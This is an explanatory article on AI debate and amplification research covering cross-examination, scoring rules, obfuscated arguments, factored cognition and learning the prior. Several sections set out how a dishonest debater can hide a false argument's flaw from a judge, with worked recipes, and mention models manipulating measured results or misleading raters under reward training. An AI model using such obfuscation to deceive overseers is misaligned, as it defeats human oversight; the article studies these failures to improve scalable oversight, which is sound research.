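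Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but an opponent can ask about far too many things for this to work. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that has no information about what happened later. This became cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

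The saved copy has no information about which half of the argument is now under attack. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it answers that the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge two conflicting answers. If it avoids answering, the honest debater can quote the evasion as soon as the opponent relies on that point. Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still get around this.

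The honest debater also has to predict what the copy will say. One reader objected that two copies of a model might each focus on their own case and know little about the other's. Barnes answered this kind of worry by saying that the debaters would share their internal activations as well as their weights, so each would have access to what the other was planning.

The team couldn't save copies of human debaters, so it needed substitutes. In one version, debaters told each other beforehand how they would answer questions about their statements. If an answer still surprised a debater, the debate went back to the earlier point and that debater could choose different moves. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

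In another version, debaters worked in teams, and a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the question. This encouraged debaters to leave clear notes. In an early, untested form, a debater who suspected the opponent of changing an answer could issue a challenge. The challenger's partner then saw two answers and won the debate by correctly guessing which one came from the uninformed teammate. A reader pointed out that any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should issue a challenge, since a blind guess is right half the time.

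### Why cross-examination could extend debate to NEXP

Without cross-examination, debate can only settle questions in PSPACE. An algorithm with enough memory to hold one transcript can find the best moves by trying every possible debate in turn, so it can answer any question that debate can settle.

Debaters can run into this limit when a claim is ambiguous. For example, they might debate a computation with 2ⁿ steps, where the computer's memory at any moment holds more than the judge can read. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and describes the state of the memory halfway through. In the prime-counting debate, each half of the range came with an exact number, so Bob could tell which half was wrong. Here the debater can give only a vague description of the halfway state. After two rounds, exponentially many exact states may fit the description and follow from the start of the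 disputed stretch, and exponentially many may fit it and lead to the end, although no state does both. The honest debater would need an infeasible number of questions to find out which half to attack.

Cross-examination gives the honest debater something definite to attack:

1. The system saves a copy of the dishonest debater at the start. Anyone can ask it for a single bit of the memory at any step, and it does not know why they are asking.
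2. For each bit, the copy gives one answer more often than the other. Together, its most frequent answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down.
3. The final result is false, so at least one step in this record must be wrong. The honest debater knows how the copy would answer and repeatedly picks the half that contains a wrong step.
4. The debate reaches that step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater gives the same bits as the copy, the judge sees the mistake. If not, the honest debater asks the copy again and quotes the contradiction.

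The saved copy can stand in for the exponentially long proof behind a "yes" answer in NEXP, because the debaters can ask about any part of the proof without anyone reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate that questioning such a copy of a language model only requires deleting the debate's earlier messages from the model's context.

*Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) assigns amplification with a restricted form of HCH to the complexity class EXP, the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. This class lies between those of ordinary debate and debate with cross-examination.

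In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their method for checking a logic circuit to the judge's own reasoning. After the debate, Alice writes out the steps that lead to the verdict, and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes. The paper leaves open whether the judge's work would stay this small if the debaters had limited computation.

Like the PSPACE theorem, the NEXP result requires debaters with unlimited computation, because they must find a wrong step in an exponentially long record. Barnes told Filan that real models clearly cannot solve every problem in NEXP. The hope was that models would have learned shortcuts for some problems that look intractable to people.

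### Paying to choose the next claim

The 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose which claim the next round would be about, as a deliberately hard test. If a randomly selected debater chooses each time instead, the dishonest one can return to the same question whenever it is selected, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can decide. Barnes worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in a draw is useless for training.

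In Barnes and Christiano's solution, both debaters say after each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater picks the next claim, and if both will, chance decides who picks. An honest debater who has seen a mistake can give up points several times, because exposing the mistake will win them back. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to find and only loses points by continuing.

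### Scoring uncertain claims

Debaters often have to answer with a probability, so it matters how the rules reward better answers. Suppose that, given everything the debaters know, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Training models to win under this rule would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

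A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because a debater gets the highest expected score by stating the probability it really believes. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to the actual outcome. Scores are then zero or negative, and higher is better:

| | Score if the claim is true (98%) | Score if it is false (2%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
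| Honest, says 98% | ln 0.98 ≈ −0.0202 | ln 0.02 ≈ −3.91 | ≈ −0.098 |
| Dishonest, says 99.99% | ln 0.9999 ≈ −0.0001 | ln 0.0001 ≈ −9.21 | ≈ −0.184 |

The dishonest debater still does better in 98% of rounds, but only by about 0.02. In the other 2% it does worse by about 5.3, so the honest debater is ahead by about 0.086 on average. Barnes and Christiano therefore train debaters to maximise their expected score rather than their chance of winning. The drawback is that a model sees about 49 rounds that slightly reward exaggeration for every round that punishes it, so exaggeration can easily score better in a small sample of debates.

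Another rule handles claims that depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and that the honest answer must therefore be wrong. The honest debater has good independent reasons for its answer, so A and B cannot both be true, but it does not know which is false. If it gives each a probability of 50%, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance both are true. The revised rules make each answer conditional on the answers the opponent has already given to its own earlier questions. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true, so the probability that both are true is zero.

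### Problems that the new rules left open

Judges still had no reliable way to interpret a concession. When a debate ended because the debaters had conceded every objection, the judge was supposed to assume that each objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, and the opponent may concede a weak objection if contesting it is riskier than accepting it. The right inference depends on the debaters' strategies, which depend on how the judge will interpret concessions.

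The instructions also told judges that exactly one debater was completely honest. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy, the best play is honest, and it does not matter how judges treat two dishonest debaters. But early in training both models may be somewhat dishonest, and the verdicts might not favor the one that lies less, in which case training could not make the models gradually more honest.

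Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model, but its answers also have to match those of its own saved copies. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where a pair loses if its members choose different moves, and the members cannot agree on a move in secret. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium for training to converge to.

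The evidence that the rule changes work is informal. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done, and she and her colleagues said only that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. The failures are better established than the fixes, because a single debate can reveal a dishonest tactic, even though many successful debates can't rule out others. The team also acknowledged that rules that worked with human debaters might fail with superhuman ones.

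Structured rounds, cross-examination and payments all rely on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's argument goes wrong. The researchers found that a dishonest debater could prevent this with an obfuscated argument, and the team had no rule that solved the problem.

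## Obfuscated arguments: false answers whose flaw nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano set out what makes an argument obfuscated. It has to meet these conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid, and all the other steps are correct.
- The argument is so large that no simple way of going through it is likely to turn up a flaw.
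- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
- The honest debater cannot convince the judge that, if its own argument had a flaw, the opponent would have found it.

The last condition matters because the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a true argument. Suppose the honest debater gives a long argument for the right answer, and the opponent replies that it contains a fatal error too well hidden to point out. The honest debater would like to answer that an opponent this capable would have found any error by now. But that may be false, since a long honest argument can also be too large to search. Even if it is true, the honest debater may not know it, or may know it from experience with many similar arguments, which it can't show to a judge.

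The earlier rule changes fail because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. Cross-examination catches a debater who changes what its statements mean. Here, the saved copy of the dishonest debater can answer every question clearly and consistently, and the honest debater still can't tell which answer is wrong. The honest debater can accept a penalty to choose the next claim, but it has to choose without knowing which one is flawed.

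### No factor below X, no factor above X

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. RSA Laboratories published it as a challenge to find those primes. The debaters argue over whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

RSA-2048 is composite (not prime), and a computer can prove this quickly without finding a factor. For instance, a theorem of Fermat's implies that if an odd number N is prime, then dividing 2 to the power N − 1 by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. So 15 is not prime, though the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. The honest debater runs a test of this kind on RSA-2048 and defends it in two steps, claiming first that a certain lemma is true, and then that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a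 number as composite.

The dishonest debater also argues in two steps:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

The dishonest debater picks X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true. The example is cleanest if both claims cover only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. The smaller prime is below the square root and the larger one is above it, so splitting the whole range would give the honest debater one claim that is certainly false. Only one prime factor is below the square root, so exactly one of the two claims is false.

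The honest debater knows that one of them is false but can't say which without making progress on factoring RSA-2048. The number's square root is a little under 2¹⁰²⁴. A debater who could always locate the flaw would know which half of a range contains the factor, and could find the factor by halving the range about 1,024 times.

The dishonest debater can also split the range into many intervals at once, as Alice does in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, and claim that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, because the number has only two prime factors, and Bob's only option is to check every interval. If there are a million intervals, one random check has at most a two in a million chance of exposing Alice.

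As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly factored RSA-2048, although numbers of that kind look less safe than they did in 2020. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. The work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and it did not produce a faster method. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. If models learned to factor numbers the size of RSA-2048, an honest debater could attack the right interval, and a dishonest one would need a larger number or a different hard problem.

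Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the two arguments look different. The proof behind a primality test is fairly short, and a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The honest debater can explain this to the judge. If the opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas the honest debater's failure to name a factor is no evidence that the number is prime. The last condition on the list therefore fails. One reader asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the honest proof, which seems right for a proof this short.

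Some honest proofs are long, though. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. They also thought that dishonest debaters could build arguments that have the same hidden flaw but don't centre on an obviously intractable problem.

### One false leaf among a million

A dishonest debater who has to defend a false statement F can use formal logic to hide a flaw in this way, whatever F is. The statement A ⇒ F ("if A, then F") is false only when A is true and F is false.

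To argue for a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater knows. It then claims (1) A and (2) A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Because F is false, claim 1 is false if A is false, and claim 2 is false if A is true.

When the honest debater challenges one of these claims, the dishonest debater splits it again with a fresh 50% statement, B for claim 1 or C for claim 2:

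- Claim 1 becomes (1.1) B ⇒ A and (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
- Claim 2 becomes (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

In each pair, the second claim takes the first as its "if" part, so the two together imply the claim above them. These four claims are the leaves of the argument, the points where it stops. Exactly one of them is false, whatever the truth about A, B and C:

| A | The statement that decides | The false leaf |
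|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |

In the top row, A is true, so both leaves under claim 1 are true, because any statement of the form "if …, then A" is true when A is. F is false, so A ⇒ F is false. Leaf 2.1 is an implication from a true statement, C, to a false one, so it is false. Leaf 2.2 is an implication from that false leaf to another false statement, so it is true. The other rows work the same way. If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

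The dishonest debater can repeat the split as often as it likes. This split turns a true claim into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false. The argument therefore has only one false leaf, however deep it goes. After 20 levels of splitting there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, leaves, so a leaf checked at random has about a one in a million chance of being the false one.

A debate follows only one path through the tree, so the dishonest debater has to split claims just 20 times, each time in response to a challenge, instead of writing out a million leaves. The honest debater has a 50% chance of picking the right branch at each split and has to be right 20 times in a row, so it usually ends up disputing a true claim.

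Barnes and Christiano give a similar recipe for arguments in ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The claim should have enough content to support the answer if the judge accepts it by mistake, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. The dishonest debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, using the same recipe to support each of those two points. After many rounds, the dishonest debater has either ended up defending something true or collected many false but relevant assumptions. With enough of those assumptions, it can easily defend a false answer.

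### Trees of claims about icebergs and trains

The physics debates suggested that this recipe works outside logic. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Barnes and Christiano drew each argument as a tree of questions, with an honest and a dishonest answer to each. Each dishonest answer is supposed to follow from the dishonest answers below it. In one tree, a "yes" to each of two questions is supposed to show that the answer to the problem is "It speeds up". The flaw can be a step where the answers below don't support the one above, or a dishonest answer that is obviously worse than the honest one. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every question in the tree. At the early branches,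 it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

They also drew parts of the honest arguments for two problems. The tree for a problem called "Switch" already had about 30 questions when less than half of it had been expanded. The tree for "Three bergs" had more than 20 questions, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf. It also had a weak point, and the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on it. To fix this, the honest debater would have had to restructure that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air as well as in water.

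The debaters barely disagreed at the leaves of the "Switch" argument, where the widest gap was between an honest answer of about 100% and a dishonest answer of 96%. With answers this close, a judge has to be very sure of a claim to prefer the honest one. If the honest debater says 99.9%, the opponent says 96%, and the judge uses the logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater scores better on average only if the claim has at least a 98.9% chance of being true. Barnes and Christiano note that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

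Such small doubts add up over a long argument. If each of 30 independent steps has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. For the whole argument to have a 90% chance of being right, each step needs a chance of about 99.6%. A dishonest debater can therefore cast serious doubt on a true conclusion while conceding that every step is probably correct.

There is little evidence that these trees would defeat a skilled opponent. One reader noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater had spread its doubts evenly, as if it knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can build such arguments. The team had written and looked over several, and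 concluded that someone could become good at producing them with practice. Barnes was pessimistic herself, but did not think other people should necessarily be convinced.

Debaters also used the tactic in free-text debates, so the trees are not merely a product of the structured rounds. It was less clearly useful there because a dishonest debater already had easier tricks, such as ambiguity and changing the subject. The experiments may also understate the problem because people might not be naturally good at a strategy that trained models could learn, as Barnes and Christiano suggested.

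### What the judge sees

In both kinds of debate, the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether a mistake is unlikely enough for her to trust it. The steps she checks are all correct in the honest argument and almost all correct in the obfuscated one. If just one of 1,048,576 leaves is flawed, checking 1,000 at random gives her about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw, and she would have to check half the leaves to have an even chance.

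The judge still has to decide what to do when neither side can point to a mistake. If she accepts such arguments, a dishonest debater can win by obfuscating, so debate is no longer sound. Rejecting them whenever the opponent claims they contain a hidden flaw makes debate incomplete, because an honest debater then loses every time the truth needs a long argument. Declaring a draw does not help, since the honest debater then gets no more reward than the dishonest one.

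The judge could avoid this choice if obfuscated arguments had some recognisable feature. Barnes and Christiano considered two, but honest arguments can have both. The first is that an obfuscated argument does not match the reasoning that led the debater to its belief. An honest debater often can't present its real reasoning either, because it may have relied on an intuition or a shortcut that the judge has no reason to trust. It then has to justify the shortcut or build a longer argument without it. The second is that obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any of their many parts is wrong, which was also true of the honest physics arguments.

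Barnes could sometimes sense that an argument was odd. She told Filan that in mechanics, she might notice that someone had avoided an argument about energy, which is usually simpler than one about forces. But in quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Judges of AI systems will often have no idea either, because debate is meant for questions they don't understand well.

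### The first attempts at a repair

The simplest repair is to have both debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate starts, in language the judge can understand. Each debater then reads the other's argument and quotes the passages that are contradictory or unsupported. A reader proposed this in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, and the reply was that it works and is close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But the debaters can write out only fairly short arguments. If developers have enough computing power to check every step, they have little need for an elaborate debate, because both sides could write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them. The 2023 doubly-efficient protocol makes this kind of repair precise.

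Another reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step. But the honest debater may be suspicious only because it has solved many physics problems and this approach feels likely to get messy, and it cannot easily break that feeling down into claims a judge can check. Even if every expert finds the argument suspicious, that doesn't help unless one of them can explain why to the judge.

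Developers could also monitor debates for anything that looks wrong and ban particular styles of argument, as Barnes mentioned to Filan. A ban would probably work on the factoring example, where the dishonest debater openly relies on a problem everyone knows is hard. It would not work on the physics trees unless someone found a feature that honest trees lack. A ban on long arguments with many essential steps would also exclude the honest arguments for "Switch" and "Three bergs".

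A later idea is to test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she claims to have solved. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Bob may respond to her list of intervals by choosing two large primes, multiplying them, and giving the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy also claims that no interval contains a factor, Bob reveals the primes and wins. His advance knowledge of the answer is called a trapdoor. The method works only if Bob can make problems of this kind and Alice can't distinguish them from the ones that come up in real debates. If Bob picks his primes in a slightly unusual way, Alice may notice and answer honestly just for the test.

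Bob can't always make such a problem. One example uses a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled output that nobody can predict. A standard puzzle gives the solver some data and asks what to add to it so that the output takes a required form, such as starting with many zeros. Bob can't prepare this puzzle with a known solution, because finding even one solution is hard. But if the puzzle allows any output as the target, Bob can choose the input first, compute its hash and set that as the target.

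One commenter asked why Alice couldn't reply "I don't know" whenever she might be facing a test. One of the researchers answered that this would count against her only if the test problem and the original were known to be about equally hard. The researchers did not know how to state that assumption in a useful form, so they could not make the protocol work and switched to a different one, which became prover-estimator debate.

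Another commenter thought it might be more promising to show that obfuscated arguments are possible only in special circumstances. Such an argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with factoring, but it may be possible to show that it is hard elsewhere. Researchers could test this by trying to build an obfuscated argument against a primality test. Lies about a skill learned from data, such as translation, might also quickly lead to contradictions.

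The researcher who replied thought that weaker forms of obfuscation were common. When searching for the best option, Alice can offer the best she has found so far while knowing that more work would find a better one. Bob can usually beat her if he has more computing time, so developers could vary which debater gets more and see whether the verdict changes. This doesn't work for factoring, because the gap between knowing nothing and finding a factor is very wide. Someone would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with some extra structure that a protocol can exploit.

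### From PSPACE back to MA

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano had hoped real models could use learned shortcuts instead, and would explain to the judge only the parts that mattered.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. In a debate, Alice lists her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice explains only that one, for a total of about 2,000 steps. But this works only if Bob knows which step to dispute. If Alice's argument is obfuscated, he has to ask for all 1,000 explanations, which brings the total back to about a million.

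Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computation, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the same amount of computation. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this restricts debate to problems in the class MA. Proofs must then be short enough for the debaters to handle in full, which rules out the exponentially large arguments that the earlier theorems allowed.

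People could still use debate to verify arguments that are too large for them to understand unaided, as long as those arguments are small compared with the computation that goes into training. Arguments that stay correct unless they contain many flaws are also safe, because random checks will very likely find one. If an argument fails only when at least 10% of its leaves are false, 50 random checks have a 99.5% chance of exposing a failure, even if there are a million leaves.

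Barnes and Christiano admitted that objecting to MA might seem academic, but they blamed this limit for serious problems in their experiments with people. An expert often has good reason to be 90% sure of an answer. It is much rarer for the expert to be able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson can check step by step. The expert's own argument is short because it uses sophisticated concepts, which the expert may trust from experience rather than proof.

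A model would be in the same position if it answered questions quickly using concepts that didn't help it find flaws in an opponent's argument. Every argument that people could follow might be so long and unwieldy that even the model could not find an error in it. Or the model might be able to search some arguments reliably for errors but have no way to convince the judge that it could.

Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with pointing out several years earlier that debate might fail when the best play is too hard to compute, and Barnes told Filan that the original debate paper already raised this concern. She and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, and in a way that is hard to distinguish from honest debating. The problem might therefore not be limited to unusual questions, because debaters could use it as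 a general strategy for lying.

They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough to check. They saw two ways to supervise models that make such decisions. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or find reasons to trust what models have learned from data without asking for an argument in each case.

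## Iterated amplification: unanswerable sub-questions and knowledge without an argument

In iterated amplification, a person splits up questions for copies of the model, and nobody argues for a false answer. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post asked how obfuscated arguments could be a problem for it. Barnes replied that the equivalent is a decomposition containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree of questions can reach a wrong answer yet look like a good tree that reaches the right one, and people can't always tell the two apart without unpacking the entire tree. Barnes planned a longer post on the subject, but a reader who later looked for it couldn't find it.

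### How a tree goes wrong without an opponent

An adapted version of the factoring example from debate shows this. Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, and asks each of a million copies of the model whether a different interval contains a factor. Exactly one interval below the square root does, but the model can't work out which. If it gives the most likely answer each time, every copy answers no, and 999,999 of the answers are right. The person combines them and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Random checks are as unlikely to expose the mistake as they are in debate.

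Asking for probabilities may not help. Each copy might say that its interval has a one in a million chance of containing a factor. If the person treats the intervals as independent, she multiplies 0.999999 by itself a million times and gets a 37% chance that the number is prime. To get the right answer, zero, she would already have to know that one of the intervals must contain a factor.

She could instead have asked one copy to run a primality test and another to say whether the test is reliable. The model can do both, and the two answers together establish whether the number is prime. But someone who knows little number theory might find either plan sensible.

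In amplification, a person can split a question badly by mistake, whereas a dishonest debater does so on purpose. The person has to split the question without knowing which parts the model can answer, and a model that learns to imitate her splits will copy her mistakes. The error can then spread, because the next model learns to give the wrong answer directly and people rely on that answer when they split harder questions.

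The risk probably depends on how the model learns. If it imitates people, it produces decompositions that a person might have written. Some will contain unanswerable questions, but training does not favour those. If the model is rewarded according to people's ratings of its decompositions, training favours whatever looks best to them. A plausible decomposition with unanswerable parts can score as well as a good one and may be easier to produce, so training for reward can lead the model to mislead people as a dishonest debater would. This comparison is based only on incentives, and no experiment supports it.

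Barnes held a similar view about arguments that persuade people without being valid. She told Filan that if such arguments are a problem, they will affect debate and might affect amplification, which is more likely to avoid them by luck. She also said that human stand-ins are harder to use for amplification than for debate. A debate needs two debaters and a judge, but a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people, because nobody answering one part should have seen the rest.

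### Does a good decomposition exist, and can people find it?

Both schemes rely on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can settle hard questions by splitting them into parts until each part is easy. It comes in two strengths:

- **Weak:** a suitable tree exists for every question. A person can check each answer at the bottom, and can check each answer higher up if she takes the ones below it as given.
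- **Strong:** people can also find that tree themselves.

Amplification and HCH, the unlimited tree of people that amplification approximates, both need the strong version because a person splits the questions. Debate needs only the weak version because the honest debater supplies the tree. But debate also assumes that the debaters can find good trees and the flaws in bad ones, so it relies less on people and more on the AI systems. Obfuscated arguments undermine this extra assumption, since a sound tree for the true answer doesn't help a debater find the flaw in a tree for a false one.

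Barnes illustrated the difference with someone choosing where to go on holiday. In amplification, copies of that person look up the climate, flights and travel restrictions, and somebody has to think of asking about the passport. In debate, two models recommend different places, and the passport comes up because the first model gains by pointing out that it won't be ready in time for the second model's destination. The second model replies that getting the passport faster would cost less than the more expensive flight to the first model's destination.

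The weak version might imply the strong one, because a large enough tree of people could try every possible decomposition. A tree in which everyone asks two sub-questions, down through 99 levels, contains about 10³⁰ people. With perfect training, amplification would need only about 99 rounds to imitate it, so brute force is more plausible than it sounds. Sceptics answer that people get better at splitting problems as they learn a subject and form new concepts, which is difficult for people who each see one small question. Brute force also requires someone to recognise the good decomposition, and Barnes argues that this may be impossible without unpacking the decompositions.

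Even the weak version is false if taken literally. Suppose that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates. No argument, however long, could establish this today. But an AI system couldn't know it either, so its best answer is that nobody can tell, and a debate can support that answer. A harder test of the hypothesis is a case where the model has good grounds for its answer but can't turn them into steps people can follow.

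### Knowledge learned from patterns

Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step, as in logic or computation, and learning from data and generalising. Debate and amplification are designed for step-by-step reasoning. Barnes told Filan that if a debater says a rule of thumb worked on all its training data, it is unclear how a judge could check this without going through the data, which the judge can't do for every such claim.

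People rely on knowledge of this kind too. An experienced programmer can tell that some code will be hard to maintain, and most people can judge which of two towers of cards is more likely to fall. If asked why, they may have little to say except that their intuitions have been right before.

Christiano's main example, in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), is a language model trained on large amounts of English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. None of the texts are translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it should be able to explain in English what a Klingon sentence means. Where a word has no exact translation, it could give a description, such as "a small animal, probably something like a frog". But it is hard to find a training signal that makes the model explain the meaning as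 well as it can.

Human ratings don't provide one, because the raters can't tell which of two explanations is better. Debate doesn't easily help either. Suppose one debater says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says it means "minor success". They can quote sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is only weak evidence. If each sentence made "great success" 1% more likely relative to "minor success", a judge who started at even odds would need about 460 of them to reach odds of 100 to 1. After five sentences, her odds would be about 1.05 to 1. To interpret each sentence, the debaters must also agree on what its other words mean, which may be just as hard.

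The honest debater may not be able to find the right sentences anyway. Someone who can translate between Spanish and English doesn't remember every document that taught them what a word means. Similarly, a neural network may have learned a word's meaning without retaining the examples it learned from.

One commenter suggested that each debater write a complete English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would then pick a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary helped more in understanding it. Christiano replied that making debaters repeatedly produce a whole dictionary would probably take too many resources, and that dictionaries leave out most of what a speaker knows, so a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is still a mediocre translator. Another suggestion was to prompt the model so that the natural continuation is a translation. Christiano thought this would at best give the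 translation that human researchers would arrive at after studying Klingon.

Translating animal communication may become a real counterpart to this case, since no bilingual speaker could check the translations. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, note that neural networks can sometimes translate between languages with little or no paired text, and ask whether machine learning could make animal communication intelligible.

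Inaccessible information is information that a model has but developers can't easily train it to report. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on checkable questions reports it without further help. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and see, but what she is thinking is inaccessible, even though a model may have to represent her thoughts to predict her words. Similarly, a bank statement is accessible, but who really controls the money may not be.

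People could do without such information, but they may then fall behind competitors who use it. Christiano imagines a model whose intuition is that a business plan will make a lot of money. If users trust that intuition, they can oversee the model only by looking at measured results, which are incomplete and which a capable system might learn to manipulate. Hiring better-informed supervisors works only while some human has the knowledge, so it doesn't help with things a model discovers for itself, for instance by writing programs and seeing which ones run well.

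### Learning the prior

In 2020 Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior, also known as imitative generalisation. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. The method is to find a set of background notes that would let a person make good predictions about the data, then have her use the same notes to answer questions the data doesn't settle. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version using photographs of dogs.

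The people labelling the photographs know what a dog breed is, but not what each breed looks like. They have one set of correctly labelled photographs, in which every husky is standing on snow. They want to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary neural network might learn from the first set that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that any picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, but a person would find the rule about the dog far more plausible.

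The method searches for written instructions, z, that maximise

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before looking at the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability she would give to the correct label y for photograph x if she followed them, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. With some invented numbers for 100 photographs of huskies, and natural logarithms, the scores might be:

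| Instruction | Prior | Probability given to each correct label | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | −6.9 − 5.1 = −12.0 |
| A husky is any dog in a picture with a white lower half | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | −13.8 − 5.1 = −18.9 |
| A husky is a small dog with short hair | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | −6.9 − 299.6 = −306.5 |

The data rules out the small dog, and the person's common sense rules out the white pixels. The full procedure has three stages:

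1. People compare possible instructions for plausibility, and judge how likely various labels are if the instructions are right. Neural networks learn to predict these judgements.
2. A search looks for the instructions with the highest total score. As it moves to new instructions, people judge those too and the networks are retrained.
3. People use the winning instructions to label a sample from the second set, including huskies on grass. Another network learns from these labels and handles the rest.

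Each network works only on the kind of example it was trained on. A person generalizes from snow to grass, because she can see that the background doesn't matter. The result should approximate what she would say if she had studied all the data herself.

For translation, the notes would come from a helper model that explains Klingon phrases. A person would read the explanations and guess the next word in a Klingon text, and training would adjust the helper to improve her guesses. She would then use the same helper to judge proposed translations. If the explanations were too long to read, amplification or debate could help her. For example, two debaters might quote only the relevant passages and argue over what she should predict if everything in the notes were true.

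Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan. One problem is that searching over long texts is hard, because there is no simple way to tell which small change would improve them. A network could learn to imitate how people form hypotheses, which would narrow the search.

It is also unclear how much knowledge can be put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label pictures of dogs using only written instructions. They would have to go through each picture pixel by pixel, doing calculations to detect edges and shapes. The task would be much easier with a neural network whose parts were labelled, for example "floppy ears" or "tail". But if a part that detects snow were labelled "husky", the label would fit the training photographs perfectly. Someone would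 have to notice that this part ignores ears, tail and coat, and nobody knows whether people could spot such mistakes in a network that predicts how proteins fold.

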